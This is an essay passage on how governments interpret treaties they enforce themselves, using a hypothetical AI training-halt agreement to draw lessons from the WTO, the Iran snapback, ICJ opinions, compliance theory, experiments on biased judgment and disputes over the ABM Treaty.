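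A reading that let the commission sit would have served the treaties' purpose better. But even Lauterpacht defended the opinion, in a 1958 book that Gross quotes, as a "much needed warning" about how far judges can go to make a treaty effective. If the judges had invented a missing procedure, they would also have confirmed what governments feared about judges.

The Court added that few treaties cover the case where a party refuses to appoint its member. It thought the risk small because each side normally wants its own person on the panel. That may be true of a boundary dispute that both governments want settled, but under a halt agreement B would gain from delay. If A called for a commission in March and B appointed nobody, B could keep training without having to defend its reading of "human help" to anyone.

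A and B could fix this particular fault with one sentence in their treaty that lets an outside official fill any seat left empty after fourteen days, including a party's own. They could also appoint every member on the day they sign. The Court distinguished the case of a commissioner who walks out after the panel has properly formed, because the remaining members may still be able to give a valid decision. A and B would also need a shorter timetable. Under the 1947 treaties, three months could pass before the Secretary-General had any role, even if everyone cooperated, and a training run might take four months.

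In the 1950s the French jurist Georges Scelle drafted general rules for the International Law Commission that would have removed almost all of the parties' discretion over arbitral procedure. According to Gross, most members of the United Nations were determined to keep that discretion. Scelle then submitted a new draft from which, in his words, "every trace of obligation has been eliminated".

### Appeals that nobody can hear

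A party cannot stop a body from forming if the body already has its members when the dispute begins. From 1995, the World Trade Organization had such a body for appeals, the Appellate Body. It had seven members on four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. But WTO governments chose replacements by consensus, so any one government could keep a seat empty.

The United States began blocking all appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear a new appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. Governments can still appeal, however. Under Article 16 of the WTO's dispute rules, governments adopt a panel's ruling almost automatically unless the loser appeals, in which case they must wait until the appeal is over. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a body with no members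 and keep the ruling from taking effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Indonesia did it in December 2022, after a panel had ruled for the European Union against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it with the rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs.

American officials complained that the Appellate Body missed its ninety-day deadline and, more seriously, that it created obligations to which members had never agreed. Lauterpacht would have expected judges to make some law. According to Scobbie, Lauterpacht thought that judges have to be creative when they fill gaps and that judging is "nothing else than legislation *in concreto*", although judges may not interfere with established rights. Lauterpacht saw this creative role as a reason to have judges, while the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body because of it.

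This is better evidence for the governments' reply than anything Britain wrote in 1928. The most powerful member accepted a judge, disliked how the judge read the treaty, and took the power back without leaving the organisation. But the Appellate Body had worked for more than twenty years by then, and many governments wanted it to continue. In April 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. This arrangement does not cover governments that stay out, as the United States has done. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate against an opponent that appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. It would at least have a panel's ruling to support it, which the United States did not have when it threatened Air France in 1978, but it would still be deciding for itself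 to act on a ruling that had never become binding.

A and B would be more exposed than the WTO was, because consensus in a two-state treaty always requires both states. If they replace members by agreement, either can close the body by withholding agreement until the members' terms run out. The 1959 study of interpretation quotes a simple remedy from the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which the Fund's own directors "shall continue in office until their successors are appointed or elected".

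The parties also need to decide what happens while a case is pending. Under the WTO's rules, the losing party can keep the disputed measure in place during an appeal. If A and B copied this rule, B could keep training during an appeal that nobody would ever hear. If B had to stop training, it would want the body to work, but A would lose little by delaying B with weak cases unless A had to pause too.

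### Interpreters that can withhold money

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are a more encouraging precedent. Both gave their own boards the job of interpreting their founding treaties authoritatively, while the governments that drafted the UN Charter in the same period, in 1945, decided not to say who would do this for the Charter. *Interpretation by Public International Organizations of their Basic Instruments* lists nine interpretations by the Fund between 1946 and 1956 and ten by the Bank between 1946 and 1951. They cover matters that governments care about, such as when a country may restrict the movement of capital, how much it may draw from the Fund, and when the Fund may force it to leave. At the Fund, a member that disagreed with the executive directors could appeal to the Board of Governors, on which every member sits.

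If a member failed in its obligations, the Fund could stop it from using the common resources and later require it to withdraw. Members also had votes in proportion to their contributions, so the largest contributor was unlikely to be outvoted on an important interpretation.

The United States still took precautions. Its law on joining the Fund required the American representatives to ask promptly for an official interpretation of whether the Fund could lend for anything beyond temporary help in stabilising currencies. If the Fund said it could, they were to propose an amendment ruling out such lending. In September 1946 the Fund's directors limited the use of its resources to temporary assistance. A body that interprets its treaty under such pressure is less independent than the courts Lauterpacht wanted, though it did settle questions for everyone.

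A and B could not copy the voting, since any unequal split would give one of them control. They might copy the sanction if they pooled something valuable. For example, they could keep a reserve of advanced chips under joint custody, and B could lose its share if a panel found that it had trained past the trigger. B would have to believe that A would not take the chips on a pretext, so the custodian would need protection from both, which is a harder problem than choosing the panel.

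### Sanctions that some governments say have returned

Drafters can also do without a decision-maker by making one party's notice trigger an automatic result. The UN Security Council tried this with Iran in Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015. The resolution endorsed a deal between Iran and six powers to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under a mechanism known as snapback, any "participant State" in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted.

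Normally a permanent member can veto new sanctions. Here the vote was on continuing the relief, so a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not use theirs to stop it. The notifying state did not have to prove anything, since under the resolution only its own belief mattered.

The first dispute was over the word "participant". The United States had left the deal in May 2018, under a presidential memorandum on ceasing American participation. On 20 August 2020 it gave notice anyway. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that nobody had amended the list. Most of the Council, including Britain and France, replied that a state that had stopped being a participant could not use a participant's right. The Council's president took no action. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, the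 remaining members of the deal rejected this, and the Secretary-General declined to act because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration withdrew the American position in February 2021.

Both readings of the word were possible, since the text supported the American one and common sense supported the other. No judge chose between them, and the United States lost because hardly anyone acted on its reading.

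Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, so nobody could deny that they were participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran, Russia and China argued instead that the three had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and that they had broken their commitments to Iran and so could not invoke the deal against it. The three replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. Iran called its enrichment a lawful response to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to make up for it.

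On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. Under the European and American reading, the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. The UN Secretariat restored the old sanctions lists, and the European Union brought back its own measures. Iran, Russia and China called the notice void. They then declared that Resolution 2231 and all UN restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme had ended on 18 October 2025, the resolution's original expiry date. Neither side had changed its position by the end of the year.

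The procedure achieved more in 2025 than a commission with a vacant seat, because it produced a result that many governments apply, though not everyone accepts it. The resolution left the notifying state to judge the facts, but anyone who wanted to contest the notice could still dispute whether the conditions for giving it had been met.

A and B could go further than a sixty-day pause and agree that notice from either side starts the halt itself thirty days later, unless they agree otherwise. If A gave notice in March, B would have less reason to argue about restarts and more reason to look for a defect in the notice. B might say that A had not handed over its test logs first, or that A had itself broken the agreement. The clause should therefore say that a signed notice is enough, that it takes effect regardless of the sender's own record of compliance, and that a state loses the right to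 give notice when it leaves the agreement. A and B might still dispute those words, but they are easier to apply than "most AI research". The risk of abuse is greater than with a sixty-day pause because the halt would have no end date. A would have to stop too, which would discourage it from abusing the notice if it were ahead, but hardly at all if it were behind.

### An opinion that narrowed the choice

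Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. Some large emitters argued that each government alone decides what its target contains. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have under climate law generally, and the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

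The Court held that governments have only limited discretion over their climate targets. Each new target must go further than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Governments must prepare their targets with due diligence. The Court treated this as a strict standard because of what is at stake, though it expects more from countries with greater means. Together, the targets must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Court had also reviewed a state's use of its own discretion in the 2014 whaling case, but that judgment was binding on Japan and Australia, while the climate opinion is not binding on any state.

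Even so, after the opinion a government can no longer hope to persuade a court that it may set its climate target as low as it likes. It can still argue that its target is high enough, and the opinion is less help in judging that claim. The 1.5°C standard applies to nearly two hundred targets together, so if they fall short, each government can blame the others. The Court did not assess whether any individual country's target was too low.

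An opinion on a halt agreement could be similarly useful. If the General Assembly asked what "without human help" means, the Court could rule out the worst readings, such as one that counts pressing a button once per task as human help. It might also say whether restarting a stalled run counts. It would have much more trouble establishing how many restarts there had been, because it could not make either government hand over its logs.

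The climate opinion took twenty-eight months, enough time for seven four-month training runs. The Court was faster in the Peace Treaties case, where it answered the Assembly's first questions in a little over five months, but the three governments still did not appoint anyone.

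## Whether other governments' reactions hold a state to the text

An advisory opinion is not binding, so its effect depends on how governments react to it. Their reactions may also matter where no court has ruled. If B announces a reading of the halt clause that A, A's allies and most international lawyers think is absurd, B may suffer for it in later dealings. Scholars disagree about whether that prospect changes what a state does. Some think governments persuade one another, and themselves, to keep roughly to the text. Others think a state keeps to the text when this suits it, and otherwise finds a reading that lets it do what it wants.

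### Persuading people who will be back

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely break a treaty on purpose. Both had served in the US government, Abram Chayes as the State Department's chief lawyer during the Cuban missile crisis and Antonia Chayes in senior posts in the Air Force department under President Carter. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

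They trace most apparent breaches to other causes. A government may need years to change its economy, or may lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Often the wording of a treaty is ambiguous, and if there is no court, a state acting in good faith may "maintain its position and try to convince the others".

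On this account, the need to convince people constrains the state. Suppose a laboratory in B wants to go on training because its engineers had to restart fifteen stalled runs. It first has to persuade officials in its own government. According to Chayes and Chayes, opponents of a treaty inside a bureaucracy usually argue about what the treaty means, and officials settle the argument by their normal procedures, which presume that the government will follow the rule. Anyone who proposes an open violation has a much harder case to make. Some of the officials may also have negotiated the agreement, and would be embarrassed to see it fail.

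B's lawyers then have to defend the reading to A's lawyers, who have the same text and drafts and will face them again in the next dispute. Allies and the public may also be listening. If B relies on a reading that nobody believes, A will discount what B's lawyers say next time and may retaliate on unrelated matters. Chayes and Chayes expected such a reaction to a breach of the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty). They thought a Soviet defence system built in breach of the treaty would have brought "a hostile reaction across the board", whereas the same system would have led to a limited American response had there been no treaty.

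Lawyers on opposite sides can only judge each other's readings if they share some idea of what a good reading is. Johnstone (1991), in *Treaty Interpretation*, borrows the term "interpretive community" from the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who used it for readers with shared assumptions. Johnstone finds that a treaty has a narrow community, made up of the people who negotiated it and carry it out, and a broad one, made up of everyone who works with treaties professionally. Government legal advisers have a key role in both. Johnstone chose the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty as the main case because governments were unlikely to submit such a political treaty to an impartial tribunal.

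In *The Rise of Interpretive Communities in Treaty Interpretation*, Waibel (2015) agrees that legal advisers are extremely influential, because most interpretation is still auto-interpretation. But Waibel also thinks that the broad community is splitting into groups of specialists in trade, human rights or the environment, who pay little attention to other fields. Lawyers also carry assumptions from their national training. The narrow community around an AI agreement would be new and small, perhaps a few dozen negotiators and engineers. If A's laboratories have always logged restarts as maintenance and B's as interventions, each side's experts will find their own reading natural.

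Pressure from the community also probably works better against absurd readings than against merely convenient ones. Hernández writes that an interpreter cannot adopt a meaning that clearly conflicts with the words of the text, though the words do not fix a single meaning. A's lawyers could therefore shame B out of claiming that every model depends on "human help" because people built it. They would have much less success challenging B's view of the restarts, which a fair-minded lawyer in A might privately share.

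### The pull of a clear rule

The legal scholar Thomas Franck thought that clear wording could narrow the range of convenient readings. In a 1988 article on legitimacy, he argued that powerful states obey rules nobody can enforce because a rule exerts a "compliance pull" when states see it as legitimate. The first source of this legitimacy is determinacy, meaning that the text has a clear message. A state that wants to evade a clear rule has trouble justifying itself to others, and even to its own officials. Zarbiyev similarly argues that an obvious reading can carry authority without any official behind it, because it is the easiest for everyone to agree on.

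Franck opened with an example from the Persian Gulf. Early in 1988, the US Defense Department learned that a ship was bringing Chinese-made Silkworm missiles to Iran, and proposed to intercept it. The State Department objected that under the rules of war and neutrality this would be a blockade, and so an act of war. The ship went through. Franck took this as a case of the US giving up a military advantage to follow a rule.

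Franck distinguished "idiot" rules, which anyone can apply but which give silly results in some cases, from "sophist" rules, whose qualifications and exceptions give fairer results but need a trusted body to apply them. A ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computation would be an idiot rule. A and B would seldom disagree about what it meant, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. "Most AI research without human help" is closer to what the two governments care about, but it is a sophist rule, so in Franck's view it would need a trusted body to apply it.

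Adding detail to a treaty doesn't remove the difficulty. Chayes and Chayes observe that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 filled two or three pages, while the later treaty reducing American and Soviet strategic weapons (START) was as thick as a telephone book. Detail leaves less room for interpretation, but it also creates loopholes, since a government can argue that whatever the text omits is allowed.

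### Compliance that costs nothing

Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist in the study of international politics, expected much less from argument. In *Politics Among Nations*, first published in 1948, he described international law as decentralised. The states that make the rules also interpret them, and each naturally does so in the light of its own interests, so a vague rule loses whatever power it had to restrain them. Chayes and Chayes quote his conclusion that states keep their bargains "as long as it is in their interest". As Simmons points out in a review of research on compliance, Morgenthau accepted that compliance was fairly widespread, but problems arose when a rule affected the balance of power.

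In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner suggested why governments spend so much time on legal argument if it changes so little. Every government wants others to think it is a reliable partner. Reliable states talk about their obligations, and unreliable ones copy them because silence would give them away and talking is easy. Other governments therefore learn little from what either kind says. On this account, B would produce a legal defence of its training whether or not it meant to keep the agreement. Goldsmith and Posner argued that a treaty is still useful because it makes clear which acts count as cheating, but that states comply because of what they expect to gain or lose, not out of a sense of obligation.

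This explains why governments make legal arguments better than it explains which arguments they choose. If those arguments carried no information, B would have no reason to choose a plausible reading over an absurd one, yet governments employ lawyers to find plausible ones. But B's reading might only need to be good enough for friendly governments to overlook B's conduct.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply, but doubt that much can be inferred from this. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them after orchestras lose 75 per cent of their rehearsals. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and may choose ones they would mostly have kept anyway. The measure that matters is therefore a treaty's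 depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty.

Chayes and Chayes give the example, in a footnote, of the international whaling convention, whose members complied fully with the quotas its commission set. The whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

To show why depth matters, Downs and colleagues model two states that promise to cut tariffs and can punish cheating only by raising them again. Let G be what a state gains in the round when it cheats and L what it loses in each later round of punishment. Each round counts for 95 per cent of the one before, so the threat of T rounds deters cheating only if

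G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

Even if the punishment never ends, the sum in brackets comes to only 19. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than they raise the benefit of the treaty. In their example, where tariffs start at 100 per cent, the threat of two rounds can support a cut of 5 per cent, but no threat can support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

A halt on frontier training would be a very deep treaty by this measure, because both states would otherwise be training as fast as they could. A good record of compliance with shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would keep it. The model also assumes that the rounds continue. If B's breach gave it a lead that A could never close, A might have no effective way to punish B. That would weaken the first answer too, since B's lawyers would have less reason to care what A's lawyers thought of them in the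 next dispute.

Downs and colleagues' evidence from real treaties is mixed. The first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, permitted the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Both agreements were shallow. But START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, both without formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these two treaties may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system was changing. That explanation fits the missile treaty poorly, because the two governments signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. An informal threat may also have helped, since Dai reads Downs and colleagues as showing that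 the expectation of punishment for any dramatic breach was important to compliance with some of the arms agreements.

They also dispute that most breaches are innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a navy could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. The *Atago* looks like plain deception. The American case is less clear, because the navy relied on another clause, which allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack when rebuilding older ships. Each camp could cite this self-serving interpretation as evidence for its own view.

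Oil tankers are a similar case. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed, according to the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. Governments then required new equipment and let ports detain ships that lacked the certificate for it. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, which Downs and colleagues attribute to the penalty. But inspectors could also see at once whether a ship had the equipment, whereas they had rarely caught anyone discharging oil at sea, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

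### A concession that costs something

Both camps can accept that states usually comply and defend themselves in legal terms. Neither can prove its general view by counting cases of compliance and violation. Chayes and Chayes ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's constant respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The camps disagree about whether a state ever gives up something it values because it failed to persuade other governments of its reading, a narrower question that individual cases can help to answer.

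A case has to meet several conditions to count as a concession of this kind. Evidence from before the dispute, such as money already spent, should show that the government wanted the thing. The government should have put forward a reading of the text that permitted it, and the people it needed to convince should have rejected that reading. It should then have given way while the thing was still worth having, without a specific threat or a trade to explain the decision.

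A realist could answer that the state was protecting its reputation, which is also an interest. But if every wish to seem reliable counts as self-interest, no concession could be evidence against Morgenthau. It is fairer to count threats and bargains made at the time as self-interest but exclude a general concern for being believed, because argument is supposed to work through that concern.

| What the government did after others rejected its reading | What this supports |
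|---|---|
| Gave up something it still valued, with no threat or trade | Argument constrains states |
| Gave it up after a threat, in a trade, or once it had lost its value | Interest explains compliance |
| Carried on, with little effect on its other dealings | Interest explains compliance |
| Reached the same goal by a route that fitted the words | The text affected the method but not the result |
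| Left the treaty openly | Mixed, since the state stopped relying on its reading but kept what it wanted |

Franck's example of the missile ship does not quite pass the test. The United States gave up something it wanted, but the argument took place inside one government, and the legal objection was also a practical warning that Iran might treat the interception as an act of war. The Cuban missile crisis has the same weakness. State Department lawyers advised in 1962 that the United States could not lawfully use force without approval from the Organization of American States, and Chayes and Chayes think this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike. They do not say the advice decided the matter, and the danger of nuclear war was reason enough to avoid an air strike.

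American steel imports belong in the fourth row. The Nixon administration wanted fewer imports from Japan, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibited import quotas. The administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales, which reduced imports without an official quota.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a better candidate from arms control. The Soviet Union defended it for years, then admitted that it violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to remove it. Whether other governments' reactions held the Soviet Union to the text depends on what the radar was still worth to it by then and what the United States had offered or threatened.

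## Experiments on how interested parties read rules and facts

When a government defends a convenient reading of a treaty, outsiders can rarely tell whether its officials believe it, and nobody knows what they would have concluded with nothing to gain. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving different people the same file and controlling who has a stake in the outcome.

### One accident file, two sides

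In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same material. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Each participant guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had thirty minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in notional legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

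Some participants learned their roles before they read the file. Others learned theirs just before the bargaining, after they had read the file and guessed the award. Those who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award and settled less often. Earlier experiments had shown that pairs with widely different guesses tended not to settle, but this might have been because combative people both guess high and bargain hard. This experiment deals with that objection because it varied only when people learned their roles.

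Participants earned money for accurate guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias arises because people evaluate the information selectively. A's officials resemble the participants who knew their roles first, since they know whose model it is before they open the log. A and B could have engineers classify restarts from logs with the laboratory's name removed, although an expert might recognise the laboratory anyway.

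*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997), a follow-up study, tested a way to narrow the gap. Ninety-eight business students learned their roles, read the accident file and bargained in pairs for points towards a course grade. In 26 of the 49 pairs, the students negotiated without any further step. The motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by an average of $21,783, and 35 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

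In earlier work, the same researchers had only warned people about the bias before they negotiated, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. A minister who tells officials to judge the trigger impartially will therefore probably achieve less than one who makes them write out B's best argument.

Experience may not reduce this bias much either. Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias among real negotiators. Unions and boards disagreed about which other districts were comparable to their own, a choice that affects what pay looks fair. Autor points out that the negotiators' answers may have been strategic and that the study was not an experiment.

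### What people see in one video

Guessing a court award involves judging both law and fact, but other studies come closer to testing judgments of fact alone. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues cite, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Students from each university counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

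In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed all their participants the same video of a demonstration. Half believed it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed it was a protest against the US military's policy on gay service members outside a campus recruitment centre. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, participants acted as jurors in a suit by the protesters against the police who had broken up the demonstration. They had to apply a law that The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes as a ban on intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people entering or leaving the premises.

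Participants with opposing outlooks who thought they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did participants who shared an outlook but believed the protest had different causes. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, people with egalitarian and individualist views were more likely to find the anti-abortion protesters disruptive, while people with hierarchical and communitarian views were more likely to find the anti-military protesters disruptive.

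None of these jurors stood to gain from the verdict, so sympathy with a cause can be enough to change what people report seeing. Some of them may have voted for the side they liked without seeing anything different, and this design cannot fully rule that out. If A's analysts watch a recording of an engineer in B and report "human help", the result for B is the same whether their sympathies changed what they saw or only what they reported.

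Suspicion can have a similar effect. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which some volunteers took $100 in a staged theft, others took nothing, and a third group interrogated both. The researchers told some interrogators that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 per cent were. This substantially affected whom the interrogators believed guilty. Observers who heard only the recordings judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, against 30 per cent when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference among observers could be chance (p < 0.08), but it suggests that suspicious questioning makes an innocent person sound worse. An intelligence service that already thinks B is cheating could make the same mistake with B's answers about its data centres.

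### Lawyers reading treaties

Lawyers might resist these effects better, since they are trained to set aside material that does not count. *Does exposure to preparatory work affect treaty interpretation?* (Shereshevsky and Noah, 2017) tested this with drafting history, which Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets a reader use only for limited purposes. The study compared students taking international law courses with experts in the field, to see whether each group could ignore a treaty's drafting history when the rules excluded it. The excluded material affected the students' readings, but the study found no such effect among the experts.

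In their reply, *Experimenting with International Law*, Dunoff and Pollack (2017) assess the study's internal validity (whether the experiment shows what caused the result) and external validity (whether people would behave the same way outside it). External validity is the problem for a halt agreement, because the experts in the study had no stake in the answer. Ignoring a document is also easier than ignoring an interest, because the reader knows which document to leave out. Expertise does not remove every outside influence either, since the experiments in *Inside the Treaty Interpreter's Mind* found that moral considerations affected how both laypeople and experts read treaties.

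*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) is the closest test of self-interest. Canfil ran a writing contest, with about $25,000 in prizes, for 450 law students and lawyers from sixty-two countries. They were recruited mainly through American law schools, and 41 per cent had experience of legal practice. Each read an invented treaty, set in 2039, that allows every country 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and wrote a legal brief on whether a new satellite counted as restricted. Some advised a neutral registry that wanted an unbiased assessment. Others advised the government that had invented the satellite, and were told that it was a top national priority and that the government had already reached its limit. Canfil also varied whether the treaty's definitions were specific or general, and whether the satellite used familiar or new technology.

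The client's identity made little difference. On a seven-point scale, lawyers for the interested government were on average 0.27 points more permissive than the registry's, which could easily be chance. The wording and the technology mattered much more. The regression results in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* imply that, under specific definitions, the registry's lawyers averaged about +2.1 for the familiar satellite, meaning they were fairly confident that it was restricted, and −2.0 for the new one. Under general definitions the averages were +0.7 and +1.1, so the treaty seemed to cover both. The largest gap between clients, 0.6 points, came with general definitions and the familiar satellite, and was also not significant at the usual threshold.

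To justify restraint, the lawyers advising the registry relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government wrote more about its credibility and legitimacy. This supports the view of Chayes and Chayes that lawyers avoid readings they expect other governments to reject.

The result is less reassuring for A and B than it first appears. Canfil offered prizes for clear, consistent and persuasive briefs, and named a senior law professor as one of the judges. These incentives probably favoured orthodox readings, and no participant risked a career by disappointing the client. Participants also had to accept the facts in the file, so they never had to decide a factual question such as whether there had been fifteen restarts or forty.

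The wording of A and B's trigger is a further problem. Canfil distinguishes general words, such as "vehicle", which easily cover new inventions, from vague ones, such as "high", which support opposite readings equally well. The general version of the invented treaty contained both kinds, so the experiment did not test vague wording alone. In A and B's trigger, "AI research" is general but "most" is vague, and Canfil's theory predicts that interested governments will read vague words differently.

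### From volunteers to governments

Experimenters who assign people to sides at random can be fairly sure that the side caused any difference between the groups. Studies of real treaties seldom allow such confidence. But none of these experiments observed a foreign ministry at work, and a ministry might be more or less biased than a volunteer.

Rival agencies can counter a government's bias, as listing weaknesses did for the business students. Canfil gives the example of the potent tear gases that the United States used in Vietnam. The armed forces wanted them for clearing tunnels, but the Nixon administration also wanted to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare. State Department and Pentagon lawyers thought the Protocol covered tear gas, and a government review in August 1969 concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" favoured that reading. President Ford renounced most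 uses of tear gas in war in 1975, but the lawyers were not the only reason. Allied governments had also objected, and American combat troops had left Vietnam two years earlier, so the United States was giving up much less.

This kind of check depends on leaders who are willing to listen. Canfil notes that some governments ask their lawyers only to justify decisions they have already made, and that others may forget to consult them. Early in his second term, President Trump signed an order that forbids government lawyers to contradict the President or the Attorney General on a point of law. Under such an order, a government with thousands of lawyers may in effect have one official reading. Agencies may also share an interest. If B's defence, industry and science ministries all want training to continue, having three of them adds little to the check.

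Governments also get less feedback than the students did. The accident study had a real award to compare with each guess, but A and B would have no ruling to learn from. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even experienced litigants learn from comparing their predictions with rulings, since it is easy to blame an unfair judge.

### Random error and bias

Two honest governments can read the same log differently because of random error or bias. Random error scatters their readings in no particular direction, while bias moves the average reading towards the answer a government would like. Suppose a model actually finished 52 of the 100 research tasks unaided. Ten unbiased teams might report anything from 44 to 60 but average 52, which is above the halfway mark. Ten teams working for a government that wants to continue training might give reports that are just as widely spread but average 46, which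 is below it.

The published results allow a rough estimate of both quantities. Each gap in the accident study combines two people's bias and two people's error. The first two rows below assume that both sides were equally biased and guessed independently. The third row uses Canfil's unadjusted regression, which estimates the effect of the client at 0.26 points.

| Readers | Bias towards own side | Random error (standard deviation) | Bias as a share of random error |
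|---|---|---|---|
| Students who read the accident file in a role | $10,900 | $14,300 | 76% |
| Students who also listed their own weaknesses | $2,300 | $20,700 | 11% |
| Lawyers advising the interested government | 0.26 points | 1.87 points | 14% |

Listing weaknesses removed almost four fifths of the students' bias but did not reduce their random error. Nearly all of them still settled, because without bias the motorcyclist's guess is about as likely to be below the driver's as above it, and when it is below, the two have little to argue about. The data on the lawyers are consistent with a bias of anywhere from 0.6 points in the client's favour to 0.1 points against. Their random error is easier to see, since lawyers with the same text, satellite and client still differed widely.

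The direction of a government's bias depends on its position. Suppose A fears that B will overtake it, and B expects to do so. A then gains from finding that the trigger for a halt has been met, and B gains from finding that it has not. Random error would make each government call for a halt sometimes too early and sometimes too late, but with bias A would keep calling for a halt and B would keep refusing.

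Averaging ten independent reviews cuts random error by about two thirds, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all ten reviewers share. A could therefore run more tests, hire more analysts and grow more confident in a slanted answer. To reduce the bias, it would need reviewers who gain nothing from the result, or at least some whose job is to argue B's side.

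## Arms control treaties that the parties applied themselves

Unlike the lawyers in Canfil's contest, governments applying arms control treaties have weapons of their own to protect. Four such treaties, on missile defence, land-based missiles, biological weapons and nuclear tests, have led to well-documented disputes. In most of these disputes, the two sides interpreted the text in much the same way but disagreed about what had happened.

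### A radar in the wrong place

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 so that neither could defend its whole territory against missiles. A large radar in the interior could help guide such a defence, so Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. But the parties also agreed to exempt large radars that track objects in space, so the legality of a radar in the interior could depend on its purpose.

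In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) said the satellite found it on a routine sweep, and criticised the Reagan administration for its silence about the find. Both governments could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, but only Soviet officials knew for certain what it was for. They told the Americans it would track objects in space, while the United States said it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place.

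By the end of 1986, officials on both sides had privately reached much the same conclusion. In June the CIA reported that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the builders had put it inland to save money and be near transport. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls this report accurate. In December Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty", according to a translation the Archive published. The Soviet government kept defending the radar in public for almost three more years. This was a failure of good faith more than a difference of interpretation, but outsiders could not prove that at the time. The CIA report stayed secret until 2000.

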